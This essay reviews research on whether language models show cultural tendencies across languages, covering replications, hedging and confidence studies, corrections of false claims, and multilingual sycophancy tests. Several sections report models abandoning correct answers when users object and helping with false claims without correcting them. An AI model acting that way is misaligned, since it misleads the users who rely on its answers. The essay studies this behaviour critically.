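In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) repeated Lu and colleagues' study with eight newer models, four from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5) and four from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B, ERNIE 4.5 and Kimi K2). They objected that the original study had used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 for each experiment, based on the same psychological scales. They found no overall effect of prompt language in any of their four main experiments and concluded that the original results were artefacts of particular models and tasks.

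Their results are less negative than that conclusion. They tested eight models in four experiments and found a language effect in seven of the 32 cases. If language had no effect, we would expect one or two by chance. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 each showed an effect in two experiments, and DeepSeek, ERNIE and Kimi each showed one in a single experiment. Claude, Gemini and Grok showed none. In an additional test with the original circles, ERNIE again answered differently in the two languages.

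Sun and Wang's design may also have hidden some of the effect. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that an instruction like this makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could remove the difference the experiment was meant to detect. The replication is stronger evidence against a general effect that appears in every model and task, because three of the most widely used model families showed no sign of one.

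### American and Chinese models on public debates

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* tested two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) on 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory." The models set out the arguments on both sides of each statement, then agreed or disagreed with it. The study scored each answer from −2 to +2 on every Hofstede dimension relevant to the statement. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory scores −2 on individualism, which means strongly collectivist.

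Models from the same four families also decided which statements were relevant to which dimension and what agreement meant. Four people checked a sample, and their scores for the individualism statements differed by 1.2 points on average, which is a lot on this scale. However, their median was usually within about half a point of the models' score.

Part of the difficulty is that Hofstede's collectivism means loyalty to one's own group, while many public debates are about duties to strangers. A patriarch who puts his family first might oppose mandatory organ donation, and this method would count him as an individualist. The dilemma about reporting a relative in Jeripity Venkata's audit has the same problem, because protecting strangers at the family's expense isn't a way of putting oneself first.

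In the study's main comparison, the American models were more individualist than the Chinese ones. But restricting that comparison to statements on which the groups disagreed can make a tiny difference look large. Suppose the groups agree on 90 of 100 statements, and on the other ten the American models take the individualist side six times and the Chinese models four times. If the individualist side scores +1 and the collectivist side −1, the average gap is 0.4 points across those ten statements but only 0.04 across all 100.

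The study also reports the average individualism scores for all the relevant statements, in both languages:

| Model | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

When each model answers in its "native" language, GPT-4.1 scores 0.15 and both Chinese models score 0.13, so only Llama stands out. Rescaled to 0–100, the American models' scores average about 56 and the Chinese models' about 53, a gap of 3 points, compared with 17 between the two countries in Hofstede's current scores. When all four models answer in the same language, their scores match the country difference even less well. DeepSeek is more individualist than GPT-4.1 in English, and GPT-4.1 has the lowest score of the four in Chinese. No model's individualism differed significantly between the two languages.

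The American models' answers supported everyone's right to decide when and how to die, while the Chinese models' answers opposed it. The study attributes this to individualism, but a company's rules on how its model should discuss suicide could have the same effect. The other dimensions don't consistently support a national explanation either. By Hofstede's scores, people in China accept unequal power far more than Americans do, yet DeepSeek's answers in Chinese showed less acceptance of it than GPT-4.1's answers in English.

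## Directness, hedging and disagreement in the text models write

A model can recommend either an individualist or a collectivist option directly or indirectly, so advice tasks reveal little about Hall's theory, which concerns how much speakers put into words. To test the theory, researchers examine the model's wording, usually by counting certain kinds of phrase.

| Measure | What researchers count | Examples |
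| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled phrases | Phrases that reject or endorse what the user said | "is false", "possibly an oversimplification" |
| Hedges and boosters | Words that weaken or strengthen a claim | "I think", "definitely" |
| Stated confidence | A percentage the model attaches to its answer | "73%" |
| Politeness markers | Apologies, polite request forms, honorifics | "I'm sorry, but", "could you please" |

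These measures can give different results for the same reply. In the invented exchange about Canberra, the Japanese reply contains one booster ("certainly") and one hedge ("may"), so a count would rate it as neutral. Someone labelling phrases by their function would notice that the reply never tells the user the sentence is wrong.

### Corrections in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* used the first of these measures. The researchers took multilingual multiple-choice exam questions and turned each wrong option into a false statement, which gave them 537 statements in each of English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They put the statements into three kinds of request. The first was a plain question about whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms about it, and in the third, a professor asked for academic papers. The student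 or professor often named a source for the claim, such as a textbook or a friend. A model could fully answer the student or the professor without mentioning that the claim was false.

The seven models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. The researchers labelled phrases in the replies as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise ("excellent and insightful") or confirmation ("validates your finding").

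Two native speakers of each language labelled a sample of 200 lines, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the rest. The native speakers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But annotators in the other four languages had first seen the lead annotator's labels on an English translation, so their judgments weren't fully independent. The judge agreed with people less on indirect pushback (0.55 to 0.69) than on explicit refutation (0.75 to 0.86), and the argument about Hall depends mainly on indirect pushback.

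The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the student and the professor. Most of the pushback in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba was indirect. Only four of the models, Gemini, Gemma and both Qwens, explicitly refuted claims less often in those languages than in English. The link to Hall is a remark about this result, and the experiment wasn't designed to test his theory.

The category of indirect pushback is also much broader than Hall's idea of high-context communication. It includes phrases such as "the accurate answer is actually", because they correct the user without calling the user's statement wrong. But a reply such as "the accurate answer is actually Canberra" leaves nothing to infer, so it is low-context in Hall's sense. Most of the Hindi corrections could be "indirect" by this definition and still state every fact explicitly.

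Differences in competence could produce the same pattern. The paper's summary lists Hindi and Yoruba as the most indirect, and these are also the two languages with the least text online. Chinese is more informative because it has plenty of text and researchers usually class it as high-context. Corrections in Chinese were also mostly indirect, and this is the study's best evidence for Hall. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison covered only statements that the model rejects when asked about them directly in the same language.

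Lack of knowledge can't explain all the missing corrections, though. Making replies begin with "Wait a minute", or its translation, often led the models to push back more. In English, some then corrected the student and the professor as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. The added opening also made models reject some true statements.

The praise is harder to explain by culture. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi. Research on human speech has found that compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South and East Asia, so a model that reproduced human habits should have praised American users more. The researchers call the result counterintuitive and don't explain it.

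The study also allows a rough test of Hofstede's power distance, although the researchers didn't present it as one. Models challenged a claim less when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. China's power distance score is twice that of the United States, so this deference to authority should be much stronger in Chinese than in English, but the researchers found that it was similar across languages.

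### What readers took from the corrections

The researchers then tested whether people notice such corrections. They recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese, and left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' text in those languages often sounded unnatural. (This is also a reason not to read too much into the wording of the Hindi and Yoruba replies.)

Each participant saw five false statements and a model's reply to each. They rated the accuracy of each statement from 1 to 5 before and after reading the reply. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to pick out the best search terms in the reply. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of four kinds of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

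Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made people more doubtful of the false statements. Even then, they judged the statement inaccurate in fewer than half of their final ratings (46.7% for English speakers and 43.8% for German speakers), compared with about 29% in both groups after indirect pushback alone. Many readers may have missed the pushback, because replies to the student and the professor averaged nearly 47 lines and only two or three of those lines contained any.

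Chinese speakers, by contrast, changed their beliefs significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. Hall's theory fits only part of this result. Readers used to hints should be better at recognizing a gentle correction, but they should also have understood indirect pushback without the affirmation, and nothing in the theory suggests that they would miss a plain statement that something is false.

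Chance or differences between the groups could easily explain the result. Each kind of reply had only about 25 readers per language, and people's responses varied a lot. The Chinese speakers were better educated on average, could live anywhere, and saw a partly different set of topics. If they already doubted some of their statements, the replies could not change their minds as much.

### How sure a model sounds

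Assertiveness also shows in how firmly a model states an answer when nobody has made a mistake. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models seldom express certainty or doubt unless prompted, so the researchers included ten sample answers in each prompt, five confident and five doubtful, with wording supplied by speakers of the language. People who reported an advanced command of the language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded.

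In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak ones such as "I think". Strong markers made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. Japanese and Mandarin are both supposedly high-context, yet Mandarin was the most assertive of the four languages and Japanese the least. Hofstede's scores don't explain the results either. China scores lower on individualism than Japan or the United States in both the old and the current figures, so Mandarin should have been less assertive than Japanese or English. Masculinity, the dimension that covers assertiveness, predicts that Japanese would be the most assertive.

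Accuracy doesn't explain the contrast either. GPT-4o answered 77% of the questions correctly in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, so its answers warranted about equal doubt in both. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the sample answers may have influenced its wording. But every prompt had the same balance of confident and doubtful samples, so the samples don't obviously account for such a large difference.

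Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how confident such phrases sound to readers. They had GPT-5 mini write answers at several levels of confidence in seven languages, and chose 80 per language, spread evenly over four levels. About ten native speakers of each language read the answers and estimated the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to being right. The table shows the average low and high estimates and the midpoint between them.

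| Language | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 47.2% | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Hindi | 39.0% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Chinese | 41.3% | 65.6% | 53.5% |
| English | 38.7% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| French | 37.2% | 62.5% | 49.9% |
| German | 36.5% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
| Japanese | 34.3% | 59.9% | 47.1% |

Hall and Hall class Mediterranean peoples as high-context, so if high-context languages sounded less assertive, English and German would sound the most assertive and Italian, Chinese and Japanese the least. Only Japanese fits this prediction. The differences come partly from GPT-5 mini's choice of phrases and partly from how people read them, and this design can't separate the two.

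Japanese readers also disagreed the most about what a phrase meant. For 20 of the 80 Japanese phrases, their estimates fell into two clusters, compared with one of the 80 Chinese phrases. One of the Japanese phrases translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some of these splits came from a single unusual reader, but in eight the smaller cluster had at least two people. In Hall's account, people in a high-context culture share the background they need to interpret a hint. These readers had only the AI's sentence and a multiple-choice question, and many of them interpreted the sentence differently from one another.

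Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 versions of openly available models, all much smaller than the leading chatbots, on 1,000 questions per language. They compared several signs of confidence:

- the probability the model gave to its chosen option
- how often it chose the same option in ten attempts
- the percentage it stated
- the hedge it wrote, converted to a probability using the readers' ratings

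The study compared how well four measures of a model's confidence were calibrated, meaning how closely each matched the model's accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on a set of questions but gets 60% of them right is off by 20 points. On these multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated attempts, hedges and, last, stated percentages.

The models were best calibrated in English, significantly better than in every other language except French. Differences in accuracy explained only part of the gap between languages. The models sounded too sure in some cases and not sure enough in others, so better calibration in English doesn't mean they were most assertive in English. The results weaken the idea that models hedge more in some languages because they know less in them. That explanation requires hedges to follow the model's internal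 doubt, and in this study they followed it only loosely.

### Giving way to the user

A model that softens a correction may still stick to its answer when the user objects. If Japanese text teaches a model to put harmony first, it should give way more readily in Japanese. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this kind of yielding in six languages. They asked 100 questions from each of two tests, then challenged the answer with messages such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". To separate yielding from ignorance, they calculated how often a model abandoned an answer that had been correct. Here are the results for three of the languages:

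| Model and test | English | Chinese | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, common misconceptions | 64% | 22% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 63% | 32% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common misconceptions | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 68% | 61% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, common misconceptions | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, exam questions | 25% | 27% | 30% |

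In five of the six rows, the model gave way more often in English than in Japanese. Qwen shows the largest difference, and it is the opposite of what a concern for harmony would produce. Competence doesn't explain it either, because Qwen was most accurate in English and least accurate in Japanese. Small samples make the individual figures imprecise, but Qwen's gap on common misconceptions is far too large to be explained by that imprecision.

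Competence seems to matter more in languages with little training text. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and found that agreement with users rose sharply in these languages, whatever the topic. But knowing less in a language doesn't always make a model more agreeable. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites a study by Aadi Palnitkar and colleagues in which models corrected health questions based on false premises more often in Hindi than in English.

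The content of a prompt can matter more than its language. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) had four models choose between a sound reply and one that merely pleased the user. The models chose the pleasing reply 12 to 16 percentage points more often for Hindi prompts set in Indian situations than for matching English ones. For one model, Sattigeri also tested a literal Hindi translation of the English prompts. Translation raised the rate by 2 points, and adapting the prompts to Indian life raised it by another 14.

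There were 50 prompts of each kind, so 2 points represent one prompt and 14 points represent seven. The human annotators also disagreed about which reply was sound on 16% to 22% of the items, about as often as the models chose the pleasing reply in Hindi. Some of the Indian dilemmas may have had a more reasonable "pleasing" answer.

Culture may also affect which opinions a model accepts. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) looked for prompts where a model agreed with the user in only one of its languages. Three models agreed only in Arabic on 28, 19 and 74 prompts, and only in English on no more than two each. The researchers think prompts on cultural and religious subjects are especially likely to have this effect. A model could pick up a religious opinion from Arabic text without becoming more indirect, so this is a different kind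 of cultural influence from the one Hall described.

### Polite and explicit, blunt and vague

Counting polite wording as a high-context sign, as the email study's marker score does, confuses two things. Hall's distinction is about information that speakers leave out, and an apology or an honorific adds words. Two invented messages from a colleague show the problem:

- "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but slide 4 gives Sydney as Australia's capital. It should be Canberra. Could you please change it before Monday's meeting?"
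- "Not this again. Fix it."

By Hall's definition, the second message, though rude, is the high-context one, because only someone who remembers the last mistake will know what to fix. A stranger could act on the first message without knowing anything else. A count of politeness markers would still class the first message as high-context, because it has an apology and a polite request, while the second has no such markers.

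Other researchers treat these as separate. *CALM* treats politeness and the handling of face as a separate dimension from contextuality. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, lists the linguist Juliane House's five dimensions of communication style, in which directness is separate from explicitness. For example, "The window is open, it's four degrees outside and I have a cold" is an indirect request, but it states all the facts. Abbaschian uses Hall's distinction "only as an orienting concept", because applying it can mean treating cultures as uniform and context as a simple binary.

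Refusals show how unreliable marker counts can be. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) analysed how 16 models refused harmful requests. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and the LLM judge found no hedges. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. By a count of apologies, both companies' models went from very high-context to very low-context in two years. Apology rates also differed between models of different sizes from the same company, at 14% of refusals for Qwen3-8B and 61% for Qwen3-32B.

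This is a problem for any comparison between languages that uses different models or models of different ages. Even with a single model, English isn't a neutral baseline. According to *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models writing in English rely too heavily on hedging and indirectness, even where people prefer to be warm and build rapport. If a model is more direct in German than in English, it might be imitating Germans accurately, or it might be hedging more in English than Americans do.

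Researchers sometimes include the theory in the prompt. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate an email from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. One version of the prompt explained that Japan is high-context, collectivist and high in power distance, that communication there is often indirect, and that honorifics are essential. An indirect translation from that prompt would show that GPT-4.5 can follow a description of Japanese style, but not that it would write that way without one. Adding honorifics wouldn't make the translation more indirect, because they don't leave any more of the message unsaid.

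A better measure of how much a reply depends on context would test what readers with and without the background can learn from it. Researchers could show a model's reply to people who haven't seen the conversation and ask them what was wrong and what the right answer is. If these readers do much worse with the Japanese reply than with the English one, while people who know the background do equally well with both, the Japanese reply depends more on context. The reader experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* comes closest, but it measured whether people changed their minds and had no group with extra background knowledge.

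### Each language has its own conventions

Linguists explain many of these differences more simply. Every language has customary ways to make a request, correct someone or express doubt. "Could you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but English speakers immediately understand it as a request because it is the normal way to ask. A model trained on English will use the phrase for the same reason it uses English word order, not because of any cultural value.

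Abbaschian describes the linguist Jenny Thomas's distinction between two kinds of cross-cultural misunderstanding. One happens because two languages express the same act in different ways, and the other because people disagree about what is socially appropriate. Hofstede's theory is about the second kind, but much of what researchers count in model text could belong to the first.

The results of Rathi and colleagues fit this explanation well. Linguists had already documented that Japanese speakers tend to use weak markers of certainty, German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones, and English and French speakers mostly use moderate ones. GPT-4o roughly followed this pattern. Terranova and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers often soften a claim with a particle at the end of the sentence, while English speakers use verbs such as "might" and adverbs such as "probably". A word list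 translated from English could easily miss the particles.

If a hedge is customary, readers should also take it less seriously. Rathi and colleagues tested this with 45 bilingual speakers each of Japanese, German and French. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which suggests that a Japanese "I think" conveys less doubt. But they also relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese (79% against 66% in English), so they may just have trusted Japanese answers more, whatever the wording.

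In *Pushback in a Haystack*, both German annotators rejected labels that treated the German words for "vivid" and "practical" as praise, although the English translations had seemed complimentary. Because conventions differ, the same adjective can raise the praise score in one language but not in another.

Someone who favours Hall could reply that these conventions come from culture and that "high-context" is a useful summary of them, but the summary is useful only if a language's conventions point in the same direction. Mandarin's apparently don't. GPT-4o's answers in Mandarin sounded very confident, while the newer models in the pushback study mostly corrected Chinese users indirectly. This comparison isn't conclusive because the two studies tested different models, but a single scale from low to high context would not have shown the contrast.

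The conventions explanation has little value unless linguists had described the convention beforehand, because almost any difference between languages can be called a convention after the fact. Linguists had already described Japanese hedges. For praise in Hindi, earlier research suggested the opposite pattern, so the models' behaviour needs another explanation.

Researchers could help distinguish the effects of conventions from those of national culture by varying the language and the user's stated country independently, as Jeripity Venkata did for advice. If conventions are responsible, a model should hedge in Japanese even for a user who says they grew up in Canada. *Pushback in a Haystack*, Rathi and colleagues, and Terranova and colleagues all changed the language without stating a country, so their results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

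## Comparing model behaviour with country scores across many languages

A difference between a model's English and Japanese replies could have almost any explanation, because the languages differ in grammar, script, politeness conventions and amount of text online, and the countries where they are spoken differ on most of Hofstede's scores. For a more demanding test, researchers measure one behaviour in many languages, give each language the score of a country where people speak it, and check whether the behaviour rises or falls with the score. If individualism makes a model blunt, its replies should be bluntest in English and Dutch, less blunt in Polish and least blunt in Thai or Korean.

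Testing whether model behaviour correlates with country scores requires many languages. With only five, as in the study of indirect pushback, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026; later retitled *Alignment Backfire*) used 16 languages.

### Safety instructions in simulated groups

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, a fixed script introduced friction, then sexual pressure, punishment for those who resisted, and enforced silence. Some agents received a short instruction to refuse to take part in abuse and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied how many agents received it and counted three things in the transcripts:

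Harm index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Each count is in standard deviations. Keyword lists identify protective speech and sexual content, and "private thoughts" are passages in parentheses or between asterisks. Fukui's second index, dissociation, adds private thoughts to protective speech and subtracts sexual content. It is meant to detect agents that talk about protecting others while withdrawing into themselves.

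The first experiment used Llama 3.3 70B in English and Japanese. Instructing all ten agents, rather than none, lowered the harm index by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by about 0.8 in Japanese. Fukui traces the reversal to the kind of protection the agents offered. About 89% of protective remarks in Japanese used relational framing, appealing to the group's harmony ("let's support each other"), compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person. Someone using Hofstede's older score for Japan would expect relational framing in Japanese. The Japanese share was the same without the instruction, so in Fukui's account the instruction only produced more remarks of the same kind.

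The reversal did not hold in other models. In Japanese, the instruction lowered the harm index by 0.50 standard deviations for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for Qwen3-Next, but neither change was significant. In English, the index fell for all three models, though not significantly for Qwen. The replication had only ten runs per condition, and the instruction did not increase protective speech in the two new models, so they may have mostly failed to follow it. Even so, Fukui chose Qwen for its extensive training on Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, so it should have been likely to show the reversal if patterns learned from Japanese text were the cause.

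### Individualism and power distance

Fukui then ran the simulation with Llama in all 16 languages, 1,174 times in total. The table shows the individualism score the study gave each language, and how much higher or lower the harm index was when all ten agents had the instruction than when none did.

| Language | Individualism score used | Change in harm index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91 | −2.49 |
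| Dutch | 80 | +1.87 |
| Italian | 76 | +1.52 |
| French | 71 | +1.23 |
| Swedish | 71 | −0.72 |
| German | 67 | −0.58 |
| Polish | 60 | −0.47 |
| Spanish | 51 | −0.39 |
| Japanese | 46 | +0.77 |
| Russian | 39 | −1.83 |
| Arabic | 38 | +0.69 |
| Turkish | 37 | −1.64 |
| Portuguese | 27 | −0.32 |
| Thai | 20 | +0.31 |
| Chinese | 20 | +0.28 |
| Korean | 18 | +0.15 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.01, and Fukui also concludes that individualism does not predict the direction of the change. Dutch and English are the hardest pair to explain by culture. The Netherlands and the United States have similar scores for individualism (80 and 91) and power distance (38 and 40), yet the two languages are at opposite ends of the results. Their masculinity scores differ more (14 and 62), but that difference does not fit the result for Swedish, which changed in the same direction as English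 even though Sweden scores 5.

"Harm" is also a misleading name for what differed between languages. When Fukui split the languages into those where the index rose and those where it fell, the groups differed significantly only in private thoughts. The instruction affected sexual content and protective speech in much the same way in both groups. So the split mostly reflects how often Llama writes asides in parentheses or asterisks, which may be a convention of fiction or online role-play in some languages.

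The study's best-known cultural result is a correlation of 0.474 (p = 0.064) between power distance and how steeply the dissociation index rose as more agents received the instruction. The abstract instead links this correlation to the split in the harm index. Fukui reasons that agents "from" a society that accepts authority will comply outwardly and keep the conflict to themselves. Thai fits this reasoning, with the steepest rise and a power distance score of 64. But Dutch and English also had steep rises despite low scores, while Chinese (80) and Korean (60) had two of the shallowest.

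Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported because the correlation passed a threshold of 0.3 that was registered publicly before the second stage of data collection. By then, the first stage had given a correlation of 0.563 in the same 16 languages, and the final slopes include the runs from that stage. The threshold was also low, since about 13% of samples of 16 languages would give a correlation above it even if power distance had no relation to dissociation.

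### How much 16 languages can show

The uncertainty in a correlation is easy to work out. Correlations can't go above 1, which makes their errors lopsided, so statisticians first convert them to a scale on which the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ × ln(1.474 / 0.526) = 0.515

On this scale, the standard error depends only on the number of languages, n:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √13 = 0.277

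The 95% interval is 0.515 ± 1.96 × 0.277, or −0.028 to 1.059, which converts back to correlations of about −0.03 to 0.79. Power distance might therefore have no relation to the result, or it might account for more than 60% of the variation between languages. Narrowing the interval to about 0.15 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 100 languages, which is more than most models handle well.

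With so few languages, including or excluding a single one can change the result substantially. Leaving out English raises the correlation between individualism and the harm index from 0.01 to 0.33. That sign is opposite to what Fukui's account of Japanese would predict, because it would mean that the instruction backfires more in individualist languages.

Having several dimensions to choose from makes a chance correlation more likely. Fukui discusses two dimensions and two indices, which allow four correlations. If no real relations existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. With all six of Hofstede's dimensions and both indices, the chance would be 46%. The tests are not actually independent, so these figures are only a guide.

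The interval is also valid only if each language is independent evidence. Ten of the 16 are Indo-European: four Germanic (English, Dutch, German and Swedish), four Romance (Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and two Slavic (Polish and Russian). Their speakers have also been in contact for centuries through trade, war and translation. If, because of these ties, the 16 languages gave only as much information as ten unrelated ones, the interval would widen to between −0.22 and 0.85.

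Studies that compare people across nations also often treat related nations as independent data points. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, generated artificial data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection. When neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other on both variables, ordinary regression found a relationship in up to 77% of the datasets, instead of the 5% expected by chance. When the strong resemblance came from shared ancestry, the figure was 36%. When they reanalysed 12 published correlations with better controls, half were compatible with no association. Only 8% of the highly cited papers on cultural values that they reviewed tried to control for such ties in any analysis.

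A well-known claim about language and saving shows how correlations across languages can mislead. The economist Keith Chen had found that people save less if their language requires them to mark the future tense. Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015), in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, tested the claim again with controls for how the languages are related. The correlation generally weakened, and it was no longer significant under the strictest test, though it survived several others. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, then tested the mechanism with an experiment on how English and Dutch speakers talk about the future, which settled more than further correlations could have. Using the future tense made people value later rewards more, the opposite of what the proposed mechanism predicts.

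### Which country does a language represent?

*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language technology, found that 72.8% of papers used language as the main proxy for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Language is a convenient proxy because every prompt is in some language, and few prompts mention a country.

Spanish speakers in Madrid, rural Oaxaca and Buenos Aires have different health systems and beliefs about illness, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out. Fukui gave Spanish a single score, Spain's 51, although most native speakers live in Latin America and Mexico's older score is 30. Fukui says the Portuguese score of 27 represents Brazil, but 27 is Portugal's older score and Brazil's is 38.

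The choice of country to represent English can by itself produce a correlation. The table uses Hofstede's older scores and changes only that country, keeping all of Llama's results the same.

| Country representing English | Individualism score | Correlation with the change in harm index, all 16 languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 91 | 0.01 |
| India | 48 | 0.28 |
| Singapore | 20 | 0.44 |

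Singapore would be a poor choice. The United States is a reasonable choice if the aim is to represent the text a model learned from, but the score would then describe the writers of English web pages, many of whom are not American, rather than the person typing the prompt. It would also be out of date, since the current American score is 60.

A single score for Arabic can't represent both Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the acceptability of 15 everyday behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, in each of ten situations. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation couldn't explain the differences between their ratings. Although the prompts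 named the country, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed to reproduce those differences, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Naming the country usually helps a little. *CULEMO* (2025), which tests whether models can predict how people in different countries feel about an event, compared prompts in the local language with and without a sentence stating where the person lives. Adding the sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1 percentage point in Spanish and 21 in Hindi, and Gemini 1.5's by 5 in Arabic. These gains suggest that the language alone did not fully convey the country. Similarly, Asseri and Asseri found that asking JEV questions in Arabic without describing a respondent did not move its answers towards those it gave for Saudi respondents.

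*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) avoided choosing one country to represent each language by comparing models with survey answers from single countries, from all speakers of a language pooled, and from the whole world. It included Danish, which is closely tied to one country, and English and Portuguese, which aren't. Hofstede's country scores don't allow this comparison.

### What else varies with the scores

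Even a reliable correlation with individualism would leave several explanations open:

- **Wealth.** Individualist countries tend to be richer. Eriksson and colleagues found that all four models made smaller errors about more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. Most of this relationship disappeared once they allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between situations.
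- **Training text.** Rich countries have produced more of the web, so a model may do better in their languages for reasons unrelated to values.
- **Script.** The harm index rose in five of the six languages that Fukui studied with non-Latin scripts, and fell in seven of the ten with Latin ones. Script therefore sorts 12 of the 16 languages correctly, although a result this good could still be chance.
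- **Translation.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translated Fukui's scripts and keyword lists, and no native speakers reviewed them. A weak list of protective words makes a language look more harmful.

Fukui checked whether the amount of training text could explain the results by splitting the 16 languages at the median. The split matched the rise or fall of the harm index in 10 languages, compared with about eight expected from guessing. This is weak support for an explanation based on training text, but such a crude check on so few languages can't rule one out.

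Another difference between the conditions was that only the English-speaking agents received the safety instruction in the language they were using. Fukui kept the instruction in English throughout because real systems often work that way. English also showed the largest fall in the harm index, and the language mismatch in the other conditions could explain part of that result. Translating the instruction would test this.

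Pokharel and Agrawal give an example of how a model's competence in a language can be mistaken for an effect of culture. In their study of models that abandon correct answers when a user objects, Llama gave way more often in the languages where it was more accurate. The correlation across six languages was 0.82 (p = 0.046) on the test of common misconceptions. Any country score that happened to be high for the same languages would also have correlated with giving way. With so few languages, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.98.

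Statistical controls won't solve this with 16 languages, because there are nearly as many plausible explanations as the data could support. Testing more models helps, since wealth and national values stay the same from one model to the next. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which examined interpersonal advice in 12 languages, found that the effects of different prompting methods on features such as tentativeness varied substantially by model.

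### Comparing models with people in each country

Some researchers test the theories on both people and models. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, collected questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers, and translated them into English where necessary. They then told models, in English, to assume they were from each country in turn and write questions on the same 16 topics. A program counted words in categories such as family or tentative language, and the researchers combined these counts into scores meant to represent Hofstede's and Hall's ideas.

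The models showed no common pattern on individualism. Llama 3 8B partly followed the expected division, with more individualist questions for Western countries. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and GPT-5 and Qwen 3 gave mixed results. Questions from the site's human users were also mixed, with those from Mexico and Taiwan the most individualist, so a model that matched Hofstede's scores on this task would have matched those users poorly.

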